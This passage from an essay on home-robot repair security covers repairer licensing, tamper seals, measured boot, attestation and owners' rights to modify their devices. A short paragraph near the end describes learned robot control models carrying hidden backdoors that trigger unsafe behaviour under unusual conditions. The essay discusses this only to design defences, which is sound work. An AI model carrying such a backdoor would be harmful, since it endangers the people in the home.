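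A federal judge dismissed the case on 11 February 2025. She read the law narrowly and saw no clear conflict with federal rules, according to Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell*. She also found that the Alliance had no standing to sue for all manufacturers. Neither finding shows whether open access is safe. The Alliance said the decision would "introduce potential security risks to our customers and their vehicles" (WBUR, 2025), and it appealed.

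Several repair groups, including the organisations behind *Closing Shop*, filed a brief supporting the state. Secure Repairs (2025), which also signed it, says real car hacks don't rely on the data covered by the law. The brief points out that the rules on health records and credit reports already give people access to their own data while requiring strong security. The comparison is fair, but it supports the compromise position better than unrestricted access, since those rules require checking who is asking and recording what they see.

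At the appeal hearing on 3 February 2026, one judge said she was "troubled" that carmakers might have to disable telematics to obey the law. The panel urged the state, the carmakers and independent repairers to negotiate a technical solution that would address the security concerns and still give repairers access (Bigelow, 2026, in *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*). Three weeks later the attorney general refused, saying that she couldn't amend the statute and that mediation would be "unproductive and dilatory". The court had still not ruled by 24 August (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026, in *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*), and it appears not to have ruled since.

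Massachusetts required access before anyone had built a shared way to authorise it, which led to more than five years of litigation. Europe first agreed on who would check repairers. This was also slow, since SERMI drew up its scheme in 2018 and got formal approval only in May 2023. But it gave European garages a working certificate, although only for security-related jobs. Legislators who want to open up access to home robots would probably do better to set up the licensing body before requiring access, or at least at the same time.

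### What carries over to home robots

Much of the car trade's method would work for robots. A robot scheme could license individual technicians, check who owns the robot for each job and reserve the strictest vetting for the most dangerous functions. It could also copy assisted reprogramming by letting a local repairer replace a robot dog's leg while a licensed specialist calibrates it remotely. Someone who repairs as few robots as Xie then wouldn't need every manufacturer's tools, but a second stranger would be connected to a machine with cameras in somebody's home.

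Robots have no common diagnostic port, which affects the cost of repairs more than it affects licensing. NASTF and SERMI mainly control who can sign in to manufacturers' websites, and any robot maker could set up a website. But a garage can use one adapter for many makes of car, whereas a robot repairer may need a different tool for every brand.

Ownership is harder to prove for a robot than for a car. NASTF's technicians rely on government documents that link a person to a numbered vehicle, and robots have no equivalent. Receipts are easy to forge or lose, and the buyer of a second-hand robot may never have had one. The manufacturer's customer account could serve as proof, but then the manufacturer would decide who counts as the owner, and the record might be lost if the company failed. Many countries also require regular car inspections, which give a second mechanic a chance to spot bad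 work, but no one inspects robot vacuums.

The car schemes also depend on large manufacturers with security departments and a legal duty to cooperate. Many robot makers are small, and some show little interest in security. Hypershell wouldn't accept reports of flaws in its exoskeleton, so it probably wouldn't run a secure service for repairers. A shared trust centre like SERMI's could do much of that work for small companies, but somebody would have to pay for it. At NASTF's prices, a full licence would have cost Xie about $36 for each of the dozen or so robots repaired by October 2026. A robot registry would probably have to charge more, because it would start with few users.

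A car rarely reveals as much about its owner's private life as a robot does. NASTF screens applicants mainly for theft, fraud and violence, which makes sense when the main danger is a stolen car. Voyeurism isn't on its list of disqualifying crimes, but it would be one of the first things to check for in a technician who will be alone with a robot that films people's bedrooms.

### A properly licensed insider

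Suppose a licensed technician comes to replace a robot's leg motor and secretly adds a second login, as the ADT technician did with home cameras. The technician would pass the first three stages of a scheme like NASTF's. The background check would find nothing, because this is a first offence, and the technician would sign in under their own name. The owner is present, the ownership papers are genuine, and the robot does need a new motor.

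A service tool restricted to the leg could stop this technician, because it couldn't add an account. This limit is stricter than the one NASTF puts on its key codes, which a dishonest technician can misuse once they have them. A robot maker can build the limit into the tool, although someone who opens the case may find a way around it.

A record would help if it listed the new login and someone read it. In the car trade, the owner normally starts the investigation by reporting a theft, and the registry then shows which technician requested the code. A robot with an extra login isn't missing and works normally, so its owner has nothing to report. An audit of the technician's paperwork wouldn't reveal the login either, because the paperwork is in order. An auditor would have to compare the robot's accounts and software before and after the repair, but researchers found that even the owner of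 a Unitree Go2 couldn't verify the robot's state.

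## How an owner can tell whether a robot was changed during service

If a technician secretly adds a login to a robot, the owner can find it by comparing the robot before and after the repair, but a trustworthy record of both is hard to get. Numbered seals, account lists and measured boot, which records the software a robot loads, would together reveal much of what a dishonest technician might change. They work less well on the small computers in a robot's joints and on the learned models that control its movements. They also can't show whether somebody copied the family's recordings.

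### Seals and tamper switches

A seal is a sticker, strap or coating that breaks or changes visibly when someone opens what it covers. An owner could put one numbered sticker over a robot dog's leg cover and another across the seam of its head, then photograph both before sending the robot away for a leg repair. The technician has to break the seal on the leg, but if the seal on the head is broken too, the owner can ask why. A broken seal doesn't show what the technician did inside, so seals are most useful on parts that the repair shouldn't involve.

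Research on how well seals reveal tampering is discouraging. In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) reported tests of 198 seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They defeated every one quickly with low-tech methods. Expensive seals were not reliably better than cheap ones, and high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many simple ones. In *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006) concluded that neither consumer packaging nor cargo seals detected tampering reliably, although they thought seals built on a different principle could do better.

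These studies are old, and the testers were specialists, so a technician in a hurry would probably do worse. The 2002 study also found that simple changes to a seal or to how people used it could often improve it greatly, but people almost never made those changes.

Seals also depend on someone checking them properly. Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008* reports that New Jersey poll workers were supposed to write down the serial numbers of the seals on voting equipment, but forgot about half the time. Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals* says the computer security expert Avi Rubin learned with practice to recognise when someone had peeled off the tamper tape on voting machines, but only "with great effort and concentration", and he did not see election judges taking that much care. A family that sends its robot away once every few years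 is unlikely to be more careful. A photograph taken before the robot leaves would help, because nobody would have to remember what the seal looked like.

A tamper switch detects electronically that someone has opened the case, and it can alert the owner immediately and record the time. *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018), a checklist for assessing robots, points out that a seal helps only when somebody inspects it, so an altered robot can do harm before then. Assessors using the checklist also check whether anyone receives the switch's alert and acts on it.

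Some devices go further and wipe sensitive data, such as their cryptographic keys, when the case is opened. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) explains that designers then have to keep ordinary events from triggering the response, because a false alarm would leave the device unusable. A home robot bumps into furniture, falls over and goes in for repair, so it would be better to record each opening of the case and notify the owner than to wipe the keys.

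### Service logs

Most robots already log when they are switched on and off, their sensor readings and how individual parts behave, and some also log when a part is disconnected. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues recommend searching these logs for signs of physical tampering. If the invoice lists only a leg repair but the log shows that the head camera was disconnected for 20 minutes, the workshop should explain why.

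A log of which files the technician opened is also one of the few ways to discover snooping.

A log includes only what the robot's software can detect, so it may omit work done while the power was off. A technician with root access may be able to edit a log stored on the robot. The robot should therefore copy each entry to the owner's phone or other separate storage as soon as the entry is made.

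Most owners couldn't interpret a log of hundreds of technical entries. They need a summary in plain words, for example that the technician replaced and calibrated the left front joint, installed new firmware and did not open the head. The full log can stay available for an expert to examine if there is a dispute.

### Signed firmware and secure boot

Signature checks stop a technician from installing software that the manufacturer hasn't approved, even if the owner pays no attention. The online version of the checklist, Alias Robotics' *The Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (2018), has assessors confirm both that updates are signed and that the robot verifies the signatures before installation, since an unchecked signature gives no protection.

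Physical safety can be a reason for these checks. Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), a specification for security chips, gives the example of a computer that could become a fire hazard if its firmware managed heat badly. It says a manufacturer may design such a computer to accept only firmware the manufacturer has approved. Firmware that limits how hard a robot's leg can push is a similar case.

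Secure boot should also catch software that someone altered after installation. But an owner whose robot starts normally still doesn't know which version is running, or whether anyone has changed the accounts and settings. An old version with a known security flaw still has a valid signature, so the robot also needs to block downgrades to it.

### Measured boot

Secure boot blocks unapproved software, while measured boot lets the software run but records what it was. A robot can use both.

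The record must be stored where ordinary software can't rewrite it. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) explains that software can't reliably verify itself, because malicious software with the same privileges can disable the program meant to detect it. Many PCs therefore have a separate security chip called a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. Its designers aimed to add no more than $1 to the price of a computer, so the chip itself should be affordable in most robots.

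Measured boot relies on a hash function, written H, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different fingerprint, and with a modern hash function nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same one. As the robot starts, each piece of software takes the fingerprint of the next piece before running it. The chip then updates a stored value:

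**new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))**

The symbol ‖ means the chip joins the two items end to end before computing the hash. Software can have the chip add a fingerprint this way but can't set the stored value directly. Each value depends on the one before it, so the final value reflects every component and the order in which they loaded.

The robot also keeps an event log that lists each component and its fingerprint. Anyone with the log can repeat the calculation. If the result doesn't match the chip's value, the log is incomplete or someone has altered it, according to *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), a guide from the internet standards body IETF.

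The chain of measurements has to start with code that nothing else has measured. Osborn and Challener say this code should be completely write-protected, because every later measurement depends on it.

The manufacturer also decides how much to measure. U-Boot, start-up software for small devices, can measure the operating system and its start-up options. According to U-Boot's *Measured Boot*, it also measures the file describing the device's hardware, but only if the manufacturer turns on that option. A robot's measured boot record can therefore omit important files.

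### A robot dog's record before and after a repair

Suppose a technician replaces the motor controller in a robot dog's front leg and updates the robot's software. This example assumes the robot's designers included the leg controller and the settings in the record, which many might not do. The fingerprints below are invented and only two characters long, whereas real ones usually have 64. The stored value starts at 00.

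| Component, in loading order | Fingerprint before | Stored value before | Fingerprint after | Stored value after | On the list of official releases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start-up firmware** | 7C | 3F | 7C | 3F | Yes, unchanged |
| **Operating system** | A9 | 88 | D2 | C5 | Yes, the new release |
| **Leg controller firmware** | 51 | 1D | 0E | 7A | Yes, the version for the new part |
| **Walking model** | B3 | E2 | B3 | 46 | Yes, unchanged |
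| **Leg calibration** | 64 | 90 | F1 | B8 | No, it differs for every robot |
| **Remote-access settings** | 28 | 5B | 91 | 2E | No |

The chip first computes H(00 ‖ 7C), which gives 3F before and after the repair because the start-up firmware hasn't changed. It then computes H(3F ‖ A9) = 88 before the repair and H(3F ‖ D2) = C5 afterwards, because the operating system is new.

From then on every stored value differs, even for components that stayed the same. The walking model has the fingerprint B3 both times, but the value stored after it is E2 the first time and 46 the second. The final values, 5B and 2E, show only that something in the chain changed, so the owner's app has to go through the log to find out what.

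Four fingerprints changed. The new operating system and the new leg firmware are both on the list of official releases. The repair explains the change in calibration, but the new numbers could still be wrong, so someone should compare them with the service record and test the leg.

Nothing in the job explains the new remote-access settings. The technician may have turned on remote support for a test and forgotten to turn it off, or the update may have changed a default. The settings could also provide a second login. The owner should turn remote access off and ask the workshop why the settings changed.

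Even experts can disagree about whether a recorded change is suspicious. Fedorkow and colleagues note that some administrators would treat starting a computer from a removable drive as a security violation, while others would consider it an authorised way to recover the machine. They also describe storing separate values for different classes of software, so that updating one class doesn't change the record of another. If the robot dog recorded its settings in a separate value, the new operating system would not affect it, and an app could detect the changed settings more easily.

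### Attestation

An owner can't rely on a robot's own report that its software is unchanged, because altered software could send a false one. Fedorkow and colleagues call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem. Attestation deals with it by having the security chip sign the report.

The owner's phone would send the robot a new random number, and the chip would sign it together with its stored values, using a key that never leaves the chip. The phone would then check the signature, recalculate the stored values from the log and compare each fingerprint with a list of reference values. A report from before the repair would fail this check because it wouldn't contain the new number.

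The comparison can show that the software is known to be good, known to be bad, or unknown. The manufacturer usually supplies the reference values, but the IETF guide also allows them to come from a third party or from the owner's idea of a "known good system". U-Boot's documentation mentions comparing a device's record with those from previous starts. An owner could save a report before the repair and compare it with one taken afterwards, even if the manufacturer publishes no reference values or has gone out of business. This would show what changed, but not whether anyone had approved the change.

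Attestation mainly covers the software a device loaded at startup. The IETF guide leaves out continuous checks of software in memory, which are much harder. The guide covers routers and firewalls, where privacy is less of a concern, and its reports identify the individual device. A company that could request such reports from a home robot at any time would learn which software the household used and when the robot was on. The owner should therefore decide who can request a report.

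The same chip can help prevent snooping. Osborn and Challener describe "sealed" data, which the chip unlocks only if the computer has started the expected software. Microsoft's BitLocker protects disks this way. A robot could seal its recordings so that a person who started it with different software couldn't read them. But a legitimate update would also change the chip's record of the software. The robot would have to prepare for the new values before the update, or the family could lose its recordings.

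It is unclear whether any home robot on sale gives its owner an attestation report. Attestation is well established in computers, but the Go2 research suggests that at least one popular robot offers its owner no equivalent.

### Public logs of released firmware

A list of official releases is only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it. A manufacturer, or someone who had stolen its signing key, could sign a special version for a single robot. The signature would be valid, and the owner could not tell that only their robot had received that version.

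A public log makes this much harder to hide. The manufacturer publishes the fingerprint of every release in a record that anyone can copy. The log accepts new entries, but nobody can secretly remove or change old ones. Hashes link the entries, much as in measured boot, so changing an old entry would produce a summary value that no longer matched the one other people had saved. With this log, the owner's phone could reject any software that wasn't listed, even if it had a valid signature.

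The log would preserve evidence of what the manufacturer released and when, but it wouldn't stop the manufacturer from publishing a harmful release to everyone. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that insider attacks on software before it is signed are particularly hard to spot. To examine a release, outside researchers would also need the software itself, since a fingerprint doesn't reveal what a program does.

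### Part identification and replacement parts

A robot can also keep a list of its parts. Its main computer reads an identifier from each camera, joint and circuit board and compares it with the one recorded earlier. This check could show that a technician replaced a camera during a leg repair. It could also show that the workshop billed a used joint as new, if the manufacturer's records include the joint's history.

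Parts pairing uses the same kind of comparison to decide whether a part will work. A robot can instead notify the owner that the part is different, without blocking it.

A serial number is weak proof by itself, because the main computer has to accept whatever number the part reports. A part with its own secret key can prove its identity more convincingly by signing a fresh random number, as the security chip does. Even then, a genuine part could contain altered firmware.

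The best-known study of this problem, *Shattered Trust* (Shwartz, Cohen and colleagues, 2017), investigated what a malicious replacement touchscreen could do if an honest technician unknowingly fitted it to an otherwise genuine phone. The screen could record what the user typed and imitate the user's touches. By exploiting a flaw in the phone's software, it could also take complete control of the phone.

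The attack worked partly because the phone's software treated the screen as trustworthy. Manufacturers expect people to plug in unknown USB accessories but often assume that internal parts are original. The malicious code ran outside the main processor, so antivirus software couldn't detect it, and it survived factory resets and firmware updates. Measured boot probably wouldn't detect a screen that only recorded or imitated touches, because every file on the phone could be unchanged.

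Shwartz and colleagues used a prototype wired to electronics outside the phone, so they did not show that someone could hide all of it inside a normal-looking screen. They demonstrated the full attack on one phone model but only crashed a second device. Google acknowledged the phone's software flaw and rated it critical.

The study's estimate that about 400 million phones have replacement screens is doubtful. It assumes that owners had replaced the screens of 20% of the world's two billion smartphones, but the survey it cites found that 21% of owners were using a phone with a cracked screen that had not yet been replaced. The study also gives no evidence that criminals were selling malicious screens.

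There is still good reason to design devices that don't trust replacement parts automatically. Shwartz and colleagues propose a small hardware filter on the mainboard that monitors messages between the replacement part and the main processor. It could catch bad behaviour even from officially signed firmware that an insider had altered. A robot might use a similar filter to reject impossible position readings from a joint, whoever made or fitted the joint.

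Later research on robots has made limited progress on this problem. In *SoK*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) reviewed 89 studies relevant to humanoid security. They list firmware tampering as a threat, and secure boot and tamper-evident hardware as defences. But they found that hardware researchers typically studied one device at a time and didn't consider how a compromised part might help someone attack the rest of a robot.

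Surve and colleagues also scored the security of three humanoids, Pepper, Digit and Unitree's G1 EDU, with results ranging from 39.9% to 79.5%. The scores cover security as a whole, so they don't measure how easily an owner could detect a bad repair. But the wide range suggests that buyers shouldn't assume one humanoid is as well protected as another.

### Account reviews after a visit

An account review is probably the most worthwhile of these checks, because it needs no special chip and most people can understand the result. After a service visit, the robot's app would list everyone who can sign in, every phone or computer currently signed in, and any permission for remote support. The owner would compare this with the list from before the visit and remove anything they didn't recognise.

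ADT adopted this kind of review after its technician's abuse was discovered. An immediate alert is even better, because the technician may still be in the house when it arrives. If the workshop needed the owner's password, the owner should also change it and sign out all other devices.

An account review can't reveal access that the app doesn't list. On a Yarbo mower, for example, the list would have looked normal despite the company's hidden remote service. The list is also normally shown to the main account holder, so a lodger or partner who suspects somebody has changed the robot's camera settings may not be able to see it.

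### Why most alarms could be false

Even a fairly accurate check would mostly accuse honest technicians if tampering were rare. The following numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose technicians tamper with robots in 1 of every 1,000 services. A check detects 90% of the tampering, but it also raises a false alarm in 2% of honest services. Out of 100,000 services, the results would be:

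| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tampering** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Honest service** | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, or about 4%, would be real. In the rest, the technician would have done nothing wrong. An alarm should therefore prompt a question and a closer look, and the robot shouldn't lock itself or wipe its data in response.

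Even a check that caught all 100 cases of tampering would raise the share of alarms that are real only to about 5%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise that share to 47%. Manufacturers could do this by publishing complete lists of official releases and recording what each repair should change, so that the check could ignore ordinary differences.

A second check on the flagged robots would also help. If it had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, about two thirds of the robots that failed both checks would have been tampered with. But the two checks would often make the same mistakes, because an unrecorded but harmless spare part could make a robot fail both.

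A household that had its robot serviced once a year would see a false alarm about once in 50 years, so it would probably believe the first one. A workshop that serviced 5,000 robots a year would see about 100 false alarms, and its staff might start ignoring alarms. Whoever explains an alarm to the owner should say how often such alarms are harmless.

The absence of an alarm is more informative in this example. It lowers the chance of tampering from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800, but only for the kinds of tampering the check can detect. It would not reassure an owner who worries that video was copied.

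### Why robots are harder to check than computers

Mayoral Vilches and colleagues describe a robot as a "network of computers", but measured boot on the main computer normally covers only the software that computer loads. A leg controller may start from its own memory, so its firmware appears in the record only if the designers provide a way to measure it. Even then, if the controller has no protected key, the main computer cannot verify the controller's report of what it is running.

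The IETF guide doesn't solve this problem. It excludes devices that users assemble from several companies' hardware and software, because these need additional coordination. Most home robots come assembled, but one with another company's replacement joint would start to resemble such a device. Manufacturers could give every controller its own security hardware. At $1 each, the target price for a PC's chip, this would add about $30 to a robot with 30 joints, which seems reasonable for a $20,000 humanoid, although the engineering work would cost far more.

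Calibration is supposed to change when a technician replaces a joint, and the correct numbers differ from one robot to another, so a fingerprint can't distinguish a good calibration from a dangerous one. The robot should instead compare the numbers with a permitted range and with the previous calibration, then move the joint slowly as a test.

Alias Robotics recommends that a robot stop as soon as someone disables or modifies a safety-critical component. This makes sense for a missing proximity sensor, since the robot could no longer detect obstacles. But if the rule applied to every modification, it would also disable a robot after a legitimate repair, so the robot needs a way to accept a new part once the part has passed its tests.

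Learned control models are probably the hardest part to check. A fingerprint can reveal that someone replaced the model, but only if the owner has the fingerprint of a trusted original, and it doesn't show how the new model will behave. The model may also consist of several files. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robots that use large AI models, includes adapters, small add-ons that modify a model's behaviour. The robot should record the fingerprints of any adapters as well as the main file.

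If a robot keeps learning in the home, its model will soon differ from every official release, so the owner can't use a release to check for tampering. The owner could still save a fingerprint of the model just before the repair and pause learning until the robot comes back. A leg repair shouldn't normally change the model, so a different fingerprint would need an explanation.

The manufacturer's original model may also be compromised. Gong and colleagues describe how a model with a hidden backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, could eventually make a robot act unsafely. If the backdoor was there when the manufacturer signed the model, the fingerprint would still match. Behaviour tests may reveal obvious problems, such as a robot that walks too fast or ignores a command to stop, but they can't cover every situation in a home, so they could easily miss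 a backdoor that needs an unusual trigger.

Limits outside the model can reduce the harm when these checks fail. Surve and colleagues call for hard limits at the control level. If a leg's own firmware capped its force, an altered walking model could still make the robot walk badly, but it couldn't make the leg push harder than that. A technician could test the cap after a repair by measuring how hard the leg pushes, without understanding the model.

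## Tamper-evidence and the owner's right to change the robot

Owners should be free to change their home robots, but they don't need to be able to hide those changes from the people who live with them. A lodger or a patient usually can't inspect a robot's software, so they would benefit from a record of changes that nobody, including the owner, can falsify. The main danger is that manufacturers could use this record to punish owners for changing their robots. Keeping the record in the home would reduce that danger but not remove it.

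### Changing, hiding and refusing to report

An owner might want three separate powers over a robot vacuum. The first is to change it by installing different software. The second is to hide that change by making the vacuum report that it still runs the official software. The third is to refuse to report by stopping the vacuum from sending anything to the manufacturer.

Few owners have a good reason to hide a change to the robot from their own household, but they may well want to hide it from a manufacturer that would respond by ending the warranty or cutting off the app. If owners would lose the use of the robot by refusing to report changes, hiding them may be the only way to keep control of it. They would have much less need to hide changes if they could refuse to report them without losing anything.

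### Why owners replace a vacuum's software

Valetudo is free software that replaces the manufacturer's cloud service on some robot vacuums. The manufacturer's firmware still handles cleaning and navigation, but the maps stay in the home, and the owner controls the vacuum through a web page instead of the manufacturer's app. Besides privacy, Valetudo's *Cloud replacement for vacuum robots enabling local-only operation* gives practical reasons for switching. The vacuum keeps working if the manufacturer closes its servers, and no forced update can remove a feature the owner paid for.

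The owner also becomes responsible for installing security updates. The manufacturer's app stops working, and Valetudo warns that the owner cannot go back to the original software. Installation takes some knowledge of Linux and perhaps of electronics, so most households will never try it.

Dennis Giese, a security researcher, works with Valetudo's developer to get root access to new robot vacuums. In his talk *Vacuum robot security and privacy*, Giese (2023) said that a vacuum can send its manufacturer a couple of hundred megabytes a month. Root access is also useful for repairs, and Giese uses it to help owners find out why their vacuums have broken, often just after the one-year American warranty ends.

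Owners often gain control of their robots through the same kinds of weakness that worry security researchers. Valetudo's *Rooting Essentials* says access usually comes from software flaws or backdoors the manufacturer left. Giese typically doesn't tell manufacturers about these weaknesses before he presents them, because the manufacturers would fix them. Most of the methods in his 2023 talk require physical access to the vacuum, so a dishonest repairer could use them but a stranger on the internet could not. Leaving these weaknesses open so that owners can install Valetudo therefore puts some risk on households that have never heard of it.

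Giese says manufacturers have responded aggressively. Dreame's vacuums began checking for modified software at a random moment during cleaning, and crashed if they found any. Some vacuums permanently disabled themselves. Roborock added a hidden route through which vacuums kept sending log files after their owners blocked its servers. Giese competes with these companies' engineers and was guessing at their motives, but he found the measures by examining the firmware.

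A random crash is a poor defence against tampering, because it looks like an ordinary fault and the owner doesn't learn that anyone changed the software. A clear notice would help far more. It would also be better to give owners an official way to change the software themselves, so that manufacturers could fix every flaw without taking that ability away.

### Android's owner-held keys

Some Android phones already give owners a way to run their own software. These phones normally start only software signed by the manufacturer, but a manufacturer can also let the user install a personal key, as Google does on its Pixel phones. The phone then accepts software signed with either key and rejects all other software.

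Under the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*, only the end user may install the key, so neither the factory nor a shop can do it first. Someone must physically confirm the change on the phone, and the phone must store the key in a way that reveals tampering. Locking or unlocking the phone, which turns signature enforcement on or off, erases the user's data.

A phone that runs software signed with the owner's key shows a yellow warning every time it starts. Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow* suggests saying that the phone is "loading a different operating system", followed by a short fingerprint of the key. An unlocked phone, which will run unsigned software, shows an orange warning that nobody can guarantee the software's integrity.

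The owner can therefore change the phone but can't easily disguise the change. This would also help against a dishonest technician. On the Pixel 2, a key can be installed only while the phone is unlocked, so a technician who secretly added one would return a phone that had been wiped and showed a yellow warning. The workshop would struggle to explain the warning, though it could find an excuse for the missing data.

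The phone's warning disappears after ten seconds. A warning like that would be little use on a robot, since many robots have no screen and people seldom watch them start. A robot could instead have a button that anyone can press at any time to hear whose software it is running.

Android's warning also reflects only the current software, so someone could run altered software on a robot for a month, then reinstall the official version and leave no warning behind. Nor does it show what the software does, so it would be the same whether the owner had stopped a vacuum from uploading maps or removed the force limit from a robot's leg. Manufacturers could protect the force limit separately by keeping it in firmware that the owner's key doesn't cover. That would still restrict the owner, but much less than locking the whole robot.

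### Schoen's Owner Override

Some people think owners should also be able to hide their changes. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, made the best-known case for this when computer makers planned to add security chips to PCs. The chips' attestation reports would let other people detect a virus, but Schoen (2003) objected in *Trusted Computing* that a report looks much the same whether a virus or the owner changed the software.

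Schoen expected companies to take advantage of this. A website could refuse anyone who didn't use its preferred browser, and a software company could lock out rivals' programs. The chip's designers replied that owners could always decline to send a report. Schoen thought this unrealistic, because owners would face enormous pressure to send one. In a shorter article, *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen called a refusal a "highly suspicious" answer.

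His solution was to let an owner who is physically at the computer make the chip sign any report the owner chooses, even a false one. Because a virus couldn't use this override, other people could still learn whether the software had changed without the owner's knowledge, but not whether the owner had changed it deliberately. *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a blog post from Princeton's CITP, agreed that the override would remove most of the technology's drawbacks and keep most of its security benefits. According to Schoen, the industry group that designed the chip resisted the idea.

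Schoen acknowledged that the override has drawbacks. Online games couldn't use the computer's reports to prevent cheating, because a player could send a false one. Nobody could safely run a program on a stranger's computer and trust the result. The override also makes it harder to enforce what he called "paternalist" policies, which protect users from their own mistakes.

These losses were small on a PC in 2003, but on a home robot the override would also remove a protection that other occupants need. A lodger who asked the robot for a report would see only what the owner had chosen to show. Schoen was worried about distant companies whose interests conflict with the owner's, and he had no reason to consider someone who lives with the owner and might be hurt if the report is false.

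A robot could let its owner withhold or override any report that leaves the home, but always give an accurate report to a person standing next to it. Manufacturers could undermine this by making people read the local report through an app that forwards it, so the local report would have to be readable without the manufacturer's app. An occupant could still pass the report on, but the manufacturer couldn't automatically collect reports from every home.

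### Whether owners should be able to rewrite the record

The argument for a binding record, meaning one that even the owner can't rewrite, runs as follows:

1. An altered robot can harm people who can't inspect it.
2. Those people need to know that someone has altered it.
3. A record helps them only if nobody can falsify it.
4. So not even the owner should be able to rewrite it.

There is good evidence that people can't always tell what a robot in their home is doing. Hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities in 2024, according to Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot vacuums get hacked*. A man in Minnesota saw that someone was using his vacuum's camera but assumed it was a software glitch. After he changed the password and sat down with his wife and son, the vacuum began shouting racial slurs. He was grateful that the hackers had revealed themselves, since they could have watched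 his family in silence.

However, nothing suggests the hackers had to alter that vacuum's software, because the official version already had serious flaws. Kaspersky mentions rooting a vacuum and disconnecting it from the manufacturer's cloud as a possible defence. An altered robot can therefore be safer than an untouched one, and a record shouldn't label every change by an owner as a threat.

It should also include the manufacturer's changes, because an occupant has as much reason to know about those as about an owner's modifications. The Body Problem's *Designed In*, an essay on connected robots, imagines a warehouse whose robots receive an update to their learned control model. Their grip improves by 4%, but they move 12% more slowly in certain aisles, and the warehouse has no way to detect the slowdown. The reasoning is sound, because no set of tests covers every situation.

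Occupants may not need to know about every change. A lodger who learns that the robot has new software can't tell whether to worry, and usually nothing will be wrong. The owner also has some claim to privacy. The record would be more useful if it described what matters to other people, such as whether the camera is recording, who can sign in and whether the force limits are still in place. A lodger could then ask a sensible question or keep the robot out of the bedroom. A small child or a person with dementia couldn't use even the clearest record, so fixed limits on force would protect them better.

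A record can help even if someone could falsify it. An ordinary list of account users exposed the ADT technician. Imperfect records catch careless people and deter some others. But the people with the most to hide will try hardest to change the record, and a false record may be worse than none because it reassures the victim.

A perfect record is also probably impossible when the owner has unlimited time with the robot at home. In 2023 Giese defeated the start-up protections on Roborock's flagship vacuum, which he considered the best-protected model at the time. Copying new entries to every occupant's phone would help, because the owner couldn't rewrite the copies other people already had.

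The strongest objection to a record that binds the owner is that it treats them as an adversary in their own home. A manufacturer could demand the record before honouring a warranty, and someone who lives alone would give up some control to protect people who aren't there. But visitors and later buyers matter too, and owning something doesn't normally include a right to deceive others about it. A car's owner may drive it as far as they like, but turning back the odometer before a sale is fraud in many countries.

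The argument therefore justifies a narrower rule than it first seems to. The record should cover changes to the robot's software, sensors, accounts and safety limits, but not how the household uses the robot. Owners should be able to erase old details as long as the record still shows that they did so. Manufacturers shouldn't be able to demand a copy of the record as a condition of using the robot. If they could, Schoen's objection would apply in full, and an override would be easier to justify.

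### The vacuum that stopped working

One owner's experience suggests that people who stop a robot from sending data to its manufacturer can already lose the use of it. An engineer named Harishankar noticed that his iLife A11 vacuum was constantly sending data to its manufacturer, and he blocked the servers that received it but left the update servers open. The vacuum worked for a while and then wouldn't turn on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum*.

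Harishankar sent the vacuum to a service centre several times. Each time, it worked there, then ran for a few days at home and failed again. Eventually the centre refused to take it because it was out of warranty. He then took it apart and got into its system through a service connection that iLife had left without a password. In the logs he found a command whose timestamp matched the moment the vacuum had stopped. When he reversed the command, the vacuum worked again.

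This is good evidence that a command disabled the vacuum, but weaker evidence of why. Harishankar wasn't sure whether someone had punished him or an automatic system had reacted to the missing data. Tom's Hardware relied on his account and included no comment from iLife, which doesn't appear to have replied publicly. A reader of the article suggested that a manufacturer might want the data to check that its robots are operating safely, since it could be liable for injuries.

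Even if that was the reason, iLife could have told the customer. Each time, the service centre's technicians reset the firmware, which removed the command, so they saw a working vacuum. A record of remote commands would have shown the technicians and the owner at the first visit what had happened. This is a good argument for records that bind the manufacturer as well as the owner.

### When the manufacturer closes or is sold

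An owner may also need to change a robot because its manufacturer has shut down. The German company Vorwerk bought Neato, an American maker of robot vacuums, in 2017 and closed it in 2023, promising to keep the cloud service for another five years. It ended the service in October 2025, about three years early, according to heise online's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud*. Owners lost the app, cleaning schedules and maps. The vacuums would still clean at the press of a button, according to Neato Robotics' *Announcement* (2025).

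Vorwerk told heise online that the old software no longer met security and data protection requirements, and that keeping it running would put customers at risk. That is plausible, since badly maintained servers have exposed thousands of robots at other companies, but it doesn't explain why owners couldn't take over. By March 2026 nearly 4,700 people had signed a petition asking Vorwerk to reverse the decision or release the source code. Vorwerk had considered releasing the code but had so far declined, because separating it from other products and settling who owned which parts would take too much work.

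In April 2026 Vorwerk offered a free replacement to European customers who had bought a Neato since May 2023 and had actively used its cloud features (Neato Robotics, *Vorwerk launches voluntary exchange program for Neato customers in Europe*). Other owners had to wait for volunteers to develop a fix. By October 2026 a free program called Vacuula had restored maps, schedules and no-go lines on most of Neato's D-series vacuums (Hesse 2026, *Neato-Saugroboter*). Owners have to run it on their own permanently connected server, so it mainly suits people with technical skills.

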